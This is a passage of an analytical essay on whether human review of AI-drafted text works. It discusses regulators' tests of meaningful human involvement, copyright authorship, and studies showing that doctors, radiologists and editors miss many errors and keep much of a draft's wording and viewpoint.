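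How much a human review can catch depends on the data the reviewer sees. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the system's data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the clock is wrong, the manager will see the same wrong times in the data, and she could catch the mistake only by asking the employee or checking another record. The senior doctor who signs a discharge letter without the notes has the same problem.

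Dutch guidance deals with this better. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the Dutch regulator wants assessors to consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm used. It also requires manageable workloads and suitable timing, whereas the Commission's definition of review leaves out time. The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests similar measures for EU institutions, including a maximum workload per shift and regular simulated anomalies to see whether operators respond. Of all these regulators' measures, the simulated anomalies come closest to testing whether a reviewer would have caught a mistake. But the checklist is a self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it isn't a formal test of compliance.

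Reviewers can have formal authority to override a system but lack control in practice, and a check of their job descriptions alone would not reveal this. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes an example from Poland, where employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories from 2014 to 2019. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often prevented them from doing so.

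People subject to a decision at least know that something has happened to them, unlike readers of an unlabelled article. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million, partly in response to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and it plans to appeal.

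The case shows that regulators will act, but they found a "complete absence of human intervention". If an employee had clicked "confirm" on each deactivation, the regulators would have had to establish what that employee knew and could have changed, which is much harder. Even without that difficulty, the fine came six years after the complaint.

These tests also apply to the decision rather than to the text an editor controls. Suppose the housing officer studies the application, rightly refuses it because the applicant already owns a flat, and then signs a drafted letter that gives income as the reason. Her involvement in the decision was meaningful, so she satisfies both the GDPR and the British test. But the applicant receives a false reason and may waste an appeal contesting it. A rule on automated decisions will not cover this error, although the duty to give reasons may.

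### Authorship under US copyright law

In January 2025 the US Copyright Office published the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The Office concluded that people can own the original expression they contribute to a machine's output, including creative changes and a creative selection or arrangement of the material, but that the machine's own expression remains unprotected. It also concluded that, with current tools, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them the authors of the output.

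This test is about authorship, so accuracy doesn't affect the result. The press officer who rewrote a statement and left a wrong figure in it may own the sentences he rewrote. The translator who checked every clause of a machine translation and changed nothing owns none of it, though she had complete control over its accuracy. Changing "one week" to "two weeks" is too small an edit for copyright, even if it corrects a fact that a patient's recovery depends on. A publisher therefore can't prove careful review by citing its copyright in an edited text.

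A reviewer could satisfy this test without checking anything, as long as they wrote enough new prose. However, a false claim of authorship is more likely to be discovered. Applicants who register a work must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than minimal, and a defendant sued for copying the text has good reason to find out who wrote it. Neither the Office nor the defendant needs to check whether the text is true.

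## Do editors notice errors in a fluent draft?

Some laws exempt machine-generated text from labeling if a person has reviewed it, on the assumption that the reviewer will notice errors. The closest measure of this is the detection rate, the share of a draft's errors that an editor corrects. In studies of doctors, programmers and medical typists, this rate has ranged from one in eleven to more than nine in ten, and the conditions they worked under seem to explain much of the variation.

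### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can make an editor accept a wrong statement because it is in the draft, or stop looking for things the draft leaves out. Psychologists call the resulting mistakes errors of commission and errors of omission. In breast screening, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an error of commission is diagnosing cancer in a healthy breast, and an error of omission is passing as normal a mammogram that shows cancer.

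For the eye surgeon, keeping a false sentence about needles would be an error of commission, and failing to ask about pain because the draft didn't would be an error of omission. The Indian doctor who left "one week" in place fits neither description well, since he noticed the problem and let it stand. A detection rate counts corrections, so it doesn't distinguish him from a colleague who noticed nothing. The patient gets the same reply either way, but the two failures would need different remedies.

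Automation bias may partly be ordinary deference to advice, whether it comes from a machine or a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. If so, reminding editors that a machine wrote the draft won't do much to help them notice its errors.

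### Why fluency and rare errors should make it worse

Clumsy wording alerts a reader to errors. When dictation software turned "otherwise forget" into "otherwise for gas that", readers could tell something was wrong without hearing the recording. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a paper on AI in clinical documentation, points out that a language model's output is fluent whether or not it is correct. An editor who relies on clumsy wording to spot errors will therefore get no warning of them.

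There is a good argument that editors miss more errors in fluent drafts, but little direct evidence. Sánchez calls this a plausible concern but found no study that had tested it. A proper test would compare how many editors catch the same error in a fluent draft and in a clumsy one.

The closest experiment concerns computer code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail and a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks didn't cover. Participants knew that the checks tested only basic functionality. They readily identified the visible failures but fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated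 their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Passing the checks made bad code look finished, much as good grammar does for a bad letter. But a failed check with an explanation is a much clearer warning than an awkward sentence, so the experiment probably overstates the effect of fluency alone. The time participants took may be its most useful finding for editing. Those who caught the defect took nearly twice as long as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing (62% against 43%). Much of their careful review involved no typing, so counting edits would be a poor way to measure it.

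A draft can also persuade through its references. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions unaided, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, because the model led them to correct 110 answers and change only 23 from right to wrong. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician's view of the citations mattered. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cases were grouped by the physicians' own ratings rather than at random. Still, these physicians checked the sources, as a careful editor should, and the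 sources often misled them.

The evidence that rare errors are harder to catch is stronger, although it comes mostly from outside editing. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect among people labelling items for AI systems. In one experiment, where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling more people's judgements raised the miss rate further, because most of the crowd was wrong. Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), expects the prevalence effect in breast cancer screening, where about 0.4% of North American women screened have the disease.

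An editor checking a good draft is also looking for something rare. The programmers' results suggest that attention can lapse quickly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the labelling experiments. If the effect carries over to text, experiments that use many faulty drafts will overstate how well editors catch errors at work.

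### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the surgeon's situation and published it in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington worked through 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with a drafted reply to edit and send. Fourteen of the drafts were sound and four contained serious errors.

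Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four flawed drafts. One had a typo in a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccination. A third failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days if untreated.

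Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to the summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The average physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one addressed all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others therefore edited each draft but sent it without adequately correcting the error, so an edit does not prove that a physician reviewed the draft adequately.

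The typo in the medicine name got past at least 13 physicians, and the ketoacidosis draft got past 15, the top of the range. The small difference is surprising because the wrong name was visible on the page, while a reader could notice the omission in the draft about the child only by thinking of diabetes. With only four errors, the study can't settle how much the type of error matters.

Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% thought them safe to use and 70% thought them accurate. All but one had just sent at least one reply containing an error. Their opinion was reasonable, since most of the drafts were fine, but it was a poor guide to whether the next draft was correct and a worse guide to how carefully they were checking. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts contributed to the missed errors, because people grow complacent as a system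 proves reliable.

The study is small, with 20 physicians and four errors giving only 80 chances to catch an error. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient could be harmed, or more careful because they knew researchers would examine their replies. More than a fifth of the drafts were seriously wrong, probably a higher share than in practice, and the prevalence effect suggests that physicians would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rarer. In practice, though, clinicians decline most drafts, and they tend to decline the worse ones.

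A more basic limit is that all the physicians worked from drafts. Some of them might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug without one, so the experiment can't show that the drafts made their replies worse. It can show how often they would have stopped a wrong draft, which is the test of control, and for each error, most of them missed it. A sample of 20 physicians is too small to base a hospital's staffing on, but a miss rate of two thirds is hard to reconcile with the belief that a qualified doctor who reads a draft will reliably catch a dangerous mistake in it.

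### Radiologists with the image in front of them

A radiologist editing a drafted report can check it against the scan, which should help them catch errors and may have done so in an early test. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had three readers, two of them still in training, report on 20 chest scans. For some scans, the readers started from a draft that GPT-4 had adapted from the original report, and the researchers had inserted one to three errors into half of these drafts. Reports that started from a draft had an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those written without one, a difference that chance could explain. The median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the drafts.

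Half the drafts had at least one seeded error, so the drafts must have averaged at least 0.5 seeded errors each. The readers therefore seem to have removed about half of the seeded errors or more, assuming the radiologist who judged the final reports would have counted each one as significant. They did better than Biro's physicians, though three readers are too few for much of a comparison.

Without the AI draft, the readers started from a standard template that describes a healthy chest, as radiologists commonly do. This template is also a draft, and it is wrong about every abnormality the patient has, but radiologists know this and overwrite it where necessary. The GPT-4 drafts had no such predictable fault. The software highlighted abnormal findings in these drafts but could not highlight missing ones.

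Acosta and colleagues did not follow their readers over a longer period. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a larger experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which five radiologists used drafted reports for 756 chest X-rays. During the experiment, the share of drafts they approved without revision rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, and their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. Hong and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign of growing confidence, and note that this did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports.

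The radiologists may have grown more confident because they learned which drafts they could trust, or because they stopped looking so hard. They approved 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so they weren't accepting every draft. Telling the two explanations apart would require the acceptance rate for wrong drafts alone. If that rate also rose, the radiologists were losing control. If it stayed level while they accepted more of the correct drafts, they were getting better at the job. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* covers a related experiment by Hong's group, which compared five radiologists with and without drafts. With drafts they were faster and their reports scored higher for quality. They also detected certain conditions more often, so a draft can draw attention to a finding as well as distract from one.

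The clearest evidence on whether people catch what a machine misses comes from mammography, where readers examine images rather than edit text. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British screening programme interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with software that marked suspicious regions. The software missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. For those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% unaided and 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked around these images slightly less with the software, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

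False marks caused no such drop. In the 14 cases where the software had marked something harmless, the readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and only 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers think readers may dismiss false marks. Readers can look at a marked spot and decide it is harmless, but when a mark is missing, they have no spot to check. If text works the same way, an omission should be more dangerous than a false statement. However, the researchers tested only ten readers and filled the test set with the software's mistakes, so the size of the drop may not hold in a clinic.

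People don't always dismiss false suggestions so easily. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists received a suggested diagnostic category for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a clinic would tolerate, so these results also show that readers can be misled, not how often they are in everyday practice.

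Sánchez offers a hypothesis that would reconcile the two experiments. Readers can check a marked region just by looking at it, but a category is a conclusion, so checking it means interpreting the whole mammogram again. In a drafted letter, a recorded allergy is like the marked region, and a judgement of urgency is like the category.

There is also evidence of healthy scepticism. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave the second opinion on a mammogram after either a human or an AI had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given it than if a human had. A study in Milan, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, found that readers resisted deliberately wrong AI advice in about two thirds of cases. In a Swedish trial of nearly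 106,000 women, which Sánchez also describes, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Readers may well miss the cancers that the software misses and still find more overall, if the software seldom misses any.

### Why the typists did so much better

The best result for human review comes from dictated notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) found that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, but doctors did only a small part of the correcting. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites these figures in a passage on how clinicians edit and approve AI drafts, so a reader could easily conclude that doctors catch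 nearly every error.

Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes that 144 physicians had dictated in 2016 at two American health systems. Speech-recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of every recording and compared each version of the note with it. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how a reader interpreted the note.

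| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians then removed about half of what was left. (Both are net figures, since an editor can add mistakes. One transcriptionist typed "hom" for "him".)

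The transcriptionists had nearly everything an editor needs. Editing was their whole job, they could replay the recording, and they returned the typical note in about an hour. The software's text averaged 38 errors of all types per note, too many for anyone to grow complacent, and many were obvious nonsense. The recording also contained everything that belonged in the note, so a transcriptionist could find omissions by listening. A doctor checking a drafted reply to a patient is looking for errors that are rarer and read more smoothly, has perhaps half a minute to find them, and has no recording of what the reply should say.

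The physicians in the study are closer to that doctor, although they had the advantage of having dictated the notes themselves. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained such a blank, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The question marks visibly interrupted the text, so fluency can't explain these misses. More likely, some physicians signed without reading.

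A prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, was at the other extreme. The physician dictated that the patient should take it every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", which left a grammatical sentence. The transcriptionist missed the change despite having the recording, and the physician signed the note.

Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. The two annotators who marked up the notes for Zhou and colleagues each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, though most of these were trivial. An editor with other work to do therefore shouldn't be expected to catch every error.

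### When editing beats writing

Whether a given detection rate is good enough depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often the same people would err without them. Suppose doctors at a hypothetical clinic edit 1,000 drafted replies a year. If 70 of the drafts are seriously wrong and the doctors catch 30% of these, they correct 21 and send 49 wrong replies. If the same doctors would have made serious errors in only 30 replies when writing all 1,000 themselves, using drafts has led the clinic to send 19 more seriously wrong replies, even though each correction was an improvement.

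Editing leaves fewer errors than unaided writing only if fewer than 30 of the 70 errors get through, so the doctors must catch more than 1 − 30/70, or about 57%. More generally, if D drafts are wrong and unaided writing would produce U wrong texts, the detection rate must exceed 1 − U/D. This assumes that editors add no errors and that all serious errors are equally bad. Biro's physicians caught about a third, which would fall well short of 57%. At their detection rate, editing would leave fewer errors than unaided writing only if fewer than 45 drafts in 1,000 were wrong.

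The error rate of unaided writing, U, is easy to forget because nobody routinely checks it. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a study in which assessors judged that 17.8% of radiologists' own chest X-ray reports missed a finding, against 18.5% of AI reports. When the two rates are that close, an editor who catches even a few of the AI's errors will end up with fewer errors than someone writing unaided.

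If the clinic buys better software and only 20 drafts in 1,000 are seriously wrong, doctors who still catch 30% of these will send 14 wrong replies, fewer than half of the 30 they would have produced without the software. Even if they stopped reading the drafts, they would send only 20. The required detection rate, 1 − 30/20, is now below zero, so editing leads to fewer wrong replies than writing unaided, however few errors the doctors catch.

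| Seriously wrong drafts per 1,000 | Detection rate | Wrong replies sent (30 if doctors write unaided) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30% | 49 |
| 70 | 57% | 30 |
| 20 | 30% | 14 |
| 20 | 10% | 18 |
| 20 | 0% | 20 |

Using drafts probably improved the doctors' answers in the Indian eye hospital without giving the doctors more control over them. Other ophthalmologists rated the answers without knowing how they were written, and Sharma and colleagues counted 14 harmful answers among those the doctors had written unaided and 7 among those they had edited directly. The edited answers also scored higher for accuracy and completeness, although the doctors had changed fewer than a quarter of the drafts. Some of the gap may come from length, since the unaided answers were about a quarter as long. Good drafts could have produced most of the improvement with very little help from the editors.

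If the clinic's doctors become careless with the better software and catch only 10% of its errors, they will send 18 wrong replies instead of 14. A manager who compares this with the old total of 49 will not notice a problem. But if the number of wrong drafts then returned to 70, the same doctors would send 63 wrong replies, more than twice as many as if they had written every reply themselves.

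## How much of the machine's wording and viewpoint survives editing?

An editor who corrects every error in a draft may still leave most of its sentences unchanged. The eye surgeon kept nearly all the sentences in his draft, though he might have written something quite different from scratch.

### Why editors stay close to the draft

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, count it among the best-documented biases in translation. In post-editing, the machine's draft is the anchor. The editor revises it but usually stops before reaching the text he or she would have written alone.

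A likely reason is that people answer a different question when they edit than when they write. A doctor writing alone has to decide how long a patient should wait before washing her hair, and answers "two weeks", while a doctor editing a draft only has to decide whether "one week" is acceptable. Doctors can find many answers acceptable that they would never have chosen, and they have little reason to change one that is already in the text. The Indian ophthalmologist who left "one week" in place because it was not completely wrong seems to have reasoned like this. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 19 people who had just written a short essay with an AI assistant, describes the same switch from "What do I think about this?" to "Do I agree with this suggestion?"

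Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't require trust in machines, so a colleague's draft would presumably influence an editor in a similar way. But the two biases can combine. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a paper on people who write audio descriptions of videos, warns that editors may lightly modify flawed text when they should rebuild it.

Edit distance can't measure anchoring, since it compares only the machine's draft with the final text. Researchers also need to know what the same person would write without a draft. Chen and colleagues made that comparison for the medical content of doctors' replies, and more recent work has done so for style.

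### Wedding vows and apologies

Baumler and colleagues recruited 100 people online and had each choose six of eight kinds of text in which people want to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. For each text, participants first listed the details to include. They wrote two texts unaided. For the other four, a language model turned their list into a draft, which they edited for at least two minutes. The analysis covers 81 participants and leaves out anyone who never edited a draft, so it describes only people who made some effort.

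To measure style, Baumler and colleagues used a program that converts a text into a list of numbers. Its developers trained it on texts by known authors, so that two texts by the same person should get similar lists even if their subjects differ. A score with a maximum of 1 measures how similar two lists are. To test the program, they gave it a text that one participant had written unaided, along with 81 candidate texts, one of which was by the same participant. It ranked the right candidate first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance, so it detects some of a person's style but misses a good deal.

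Editing made the drafts more similar to the participants' own writing. The effect size (Hedges' g), which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, was 0.55. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average edited text was closer to its editor's own style than about 71% of the unedited drafts were.

The edited texts were still closer to the machine's style than to their editors'. Where participants had rated personal style as most important, editing raised the average similarity to their own writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to machine-written texts from 0.73 to 0.69, closing about two fifths of the gap between the two. Participants didn't notice the remaining gap and rated the edited texts as no less true to their style than the ones they had written alone.

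Participants may have overlooked the machine's habits. They removed only 23% of the drafts' 254 em dashes, and they almost always kept the words "exploring", "guiding" and "understanding", which were common in the drafts and nearly absent from the unaided texts. But the program used to measure similarity may also count things that most people wouldn't call style. One participant added two lines to a draft, with a typing error and no spaces after two commas, and the text's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. Without these slips it would have been 0.70. The participant never put spaces after commas, so the program had detected a real habit, but someone who wants a message to sound personal probably has other qualities in mind.

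Another weakness of the comparison is that participants wrote the unaided texts for different tasks. A person may apologise in one style and make vows in another, so Baumler and colleagues think they may have underestimated how much of their own style participants put into the edited texts. It is harder to explain away the finding that the edited texts resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own editors' unaided writing. No participant could have noticed this, because each saw only their own drafts.

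### Telling editors who wrote the draft

If editors keep a machine's sentences because they read well, they might be less willing to keep them once they know the source. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, using abstracts of computer science papers. Their 2 × 2 trial independently varied whether editors received the published abstract or one that GPT-4o had written from the paper's contents, and whether they were told which it was.

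Hazra and colleagues randomly assigned 297 people with a background in computer science to the four groups. They call these people experts, though 80% were students. Each person edited three abstracts. One of the three was chosen at random, and the person received a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it. The reviewers compared the edited abstract with the published one without knowing who had written the draft.

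| Who wrote the abstract | Was the editor told? | Average edit distance (characters) | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know the source changed about 65 fewer characters in the machine's abstracts than in human ones, and also rated the machine's as more readable. Disclosing the source reduced the editing of human abstracts by 62 characters, a drop that chance alone would seldom produce. The drop of 35 characters for machine abstracts could easily be chance, as could the remaining difference between the two disclosed groups. Disclosure thus narrowed the gap mainly by reducing edits to human abstracts, without increasing edits to the machine's.

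On average, editors changed the human abstracts most, even though these had already passed peer review at leading conferences and presumably needed the least work. The amount of editing seems to have depended on how smoothly a text read. This did no visible harm, since reviewers accepted abstracts from all four groups at similar rates. Editors varied enormously, however, and those with doctorates changed the machine's abstracts more than the human ones.

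Disclosure may affect the kind of edit more than the amount. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compares the same four conditions. Among editors with at least a master's degree who worked on AI abstracts, restructuring made up 22% of edits by those who knew the source and 38% by those who did not. Word substitutions made up 41% and 23%, respectively. Knowing the source apparently led these editors to change more of the machine's wording and less of its structure.

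Translation students reacted differently. Cao and Zhou gave 60 of them two Chinese versions of an English passage, one by a professional translator and one by GPT-4, and swapped the labels for half the students. The students made an average of 7.48 changes to a text labelled as AI and 6.35 to one labelled as human. Each label appeared equally often on each text, so the label must have caused the difference, and some of the extra changes were probably unnecessary. Hazra and colleagues always told the truth about the source, so their study cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the text. Translation students may also expect machine errors more than computer scientists do.

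### Traces of the machine in translation

Early studies of edited machine translation found traces of the machine like those in the wedding vows. Toral reported in 2019 that post-edited translations were more uniform than human translations and had a style, called "post-editese", between the machine's and a human translator's. In 2022, Castilho and Resende found that post-edited literary translations were closer to the machine's output than to human translations. Both studies examined the neural translation systems that preceded language models.

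Language models give translators better material than specialised systems do. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which the models' translations were more varied, though still clearly distinguishable from human writing. Human editors leave much of a draft's wording untouched, so that wording reaches the reader. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52.2% of segments, and they moved away from literal wording more often than towards it. Language models that edited human drafts overwrote 87% to 99% of them.

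Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026), in *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, studied emotional intensity, a subtler feature than vocabulary. They used 121 segments of Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, translated into Italian by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model and then edited by professional literary translators. With a dictionary that records how strongly words are associated with eight emotions, they found the 20 most intense sentences in the published human translation. Then they counted how many of these sentences had a score in each version close to the human translation's.

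| Draft by | Peaks preserved in the draft | Peaks preserved after editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 7 |
| Mistral | 6 | 4 |

Even the best edited version preserved fewer than half of the 20 peaks. (The percentages printed beside these counts imply a total of 13, so at least one set of figures is wrong.) Castaldo and colleagues suggest that translators working on the Mistral draft, the weakest of the three, were occupied with fixing errors, while the fluency of GPT-4's draft led translators to make many small changes that missed the peaks. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on differences of one to three sentences.

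The published translation is also a doubtful standard. On a common measure of shared word sequences, editing increased the Mistral draft's overlap with it from 15.9 to 21.2. But editing reduced the overlap for the better drafts, from 28.6 to 25.7 for GPT-4 and from 27.1 to 25.3 for GPT-3.5, perhaps because the translators editing them read Atwood differently from the published translator. A missing peak could therefore come from the machine's draft or from the editor's own choice.

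The evidence on lost creativity is also mixed. Castaldo and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that GPT-4 approached human translators in creativity. Outside translation, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that people who had a language model write much of their essay were more likely to call the result uncreative and unlike their own voice. Baumler's participants were more satisfied, possibly because their whole task was to make the text sound like them. Those who still preferred to write alone gave more weight to the drafts' lack of originality than those who wanted to edit again did.

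### Can a draft change the editor's mind?

An editor can replace a machine's phrases with her own and still adopt its view. In the best-known experiment on this, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant, set to favour one side, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Their essays and the opinions they reported afterwards both moved towards the assistant's side. The effect recurred with a second topic. Most participants did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

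Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed 1,291 of these sessions. The median participant with an assistant accepted only 28 words from it in a 112-word essay, but the assistant influenced the choice of topics more. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

Their interviews, held after new writing sessions with a similar assistant, show how edits can leave a viewpoint intact. One writer accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", doubting that the benefits outweighed the harms. This left an unqualified claim that social media is good for society. Others shortened or reworded suggestions but kept the ideas. They felt in control because they could always change the text later, and took this as proof that the assistant hadn't influenced them.

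The newest replication is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in which Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants. In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that the assistant in the first experiment suggested phrases in favour of standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, participants' opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote unaided. This held even for the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

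The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individuals change their minds. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who had received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

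These results are consistent, but they come from overlapping teams that deliberately biased the assistants, and nobody knows how long the shifts last. They also concern suggestions that appear while a person is still working out what to say. A post-editor instead receives a finished draft. It may influence the editor less, as the list of arguments did, or more, because the editor spends longer with it.

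Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied how people edit finished drafts in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. A language model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, mostly with small changes, and preferred the final version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

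Other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. When writers used AI, they seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, as well as more optimistic and less angry. Most writers did not want to seem more extreme. But when Röttger and colleagues warned a new group about such distortions, the warnings did not reliably change how often people edited or which version they preferred.

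The experiment shows that the opinions readers attributed to the writers changed, not that the writers changed their minds. The writers had all put their views into words before seeing the machine's paragraph. Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, similarly writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI so that he knows the idea is his. This may protect a writer's opinion, but Röttger's participants still approved text that misrepresented theirs.

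Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift towards neutrality. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model as they liked. Extensive use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a firm view may have delegated more. The direction of the shift probably also depends on the instructions. Röttger's model was told to argue for a stated opinion, whereas Abdulhai's participants could ask an open question and receive a balanced answer.

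Opinions in a machine's draft are harder to check than facts. A writer can check a quotation against a recording, which stays the same however persuasive the draft is, but she can check an opinion only against what she thinks. If reading the draft has changed her view, she can honestly conclude that the draft agrees with her. A note of her view from before she read the draft gives her something more stable to compare it with.

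### When surviving wording matters

One could reply that this is no problem if the content is right. A patient wants to know when she can wash her hair, and the parties to a contract want a correct translation. Neither cares who chose the wording. Senior officials have long signed letters that their assistants wrote, and an editor who checks every fact and accepts the phrasing has also made a choice. The writers in Röttger's study welcomed help in being clearer, and 58 of Baumler's 81 participants would edit a draft again when personal style matters.

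This reply seems right for texts that mainly convey facts from a record. Rewriting a correct discharge letter in one's own voice would take time and might introduce errors. But the reply depends on wording and content being separate, and in many texts they overlap. A patient reads "some redness is quite normal" as guidance on how worried to be. In a reference, an expert opinion or a letter refusing housing, words such as "clearly" and "perhaps" show how sure the writer is, so an editor who doesn't examine them hasn't finished checking the content.

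Röttger and colleagues had people divide small sums of real money between themselves and a paragraph's author, who might return some of it with interest. Participants gave the author more when the paragraph was AI-assisted, and AI text also persuaded readers more. Both effects were largest where the AI had most changed how the writer came across.

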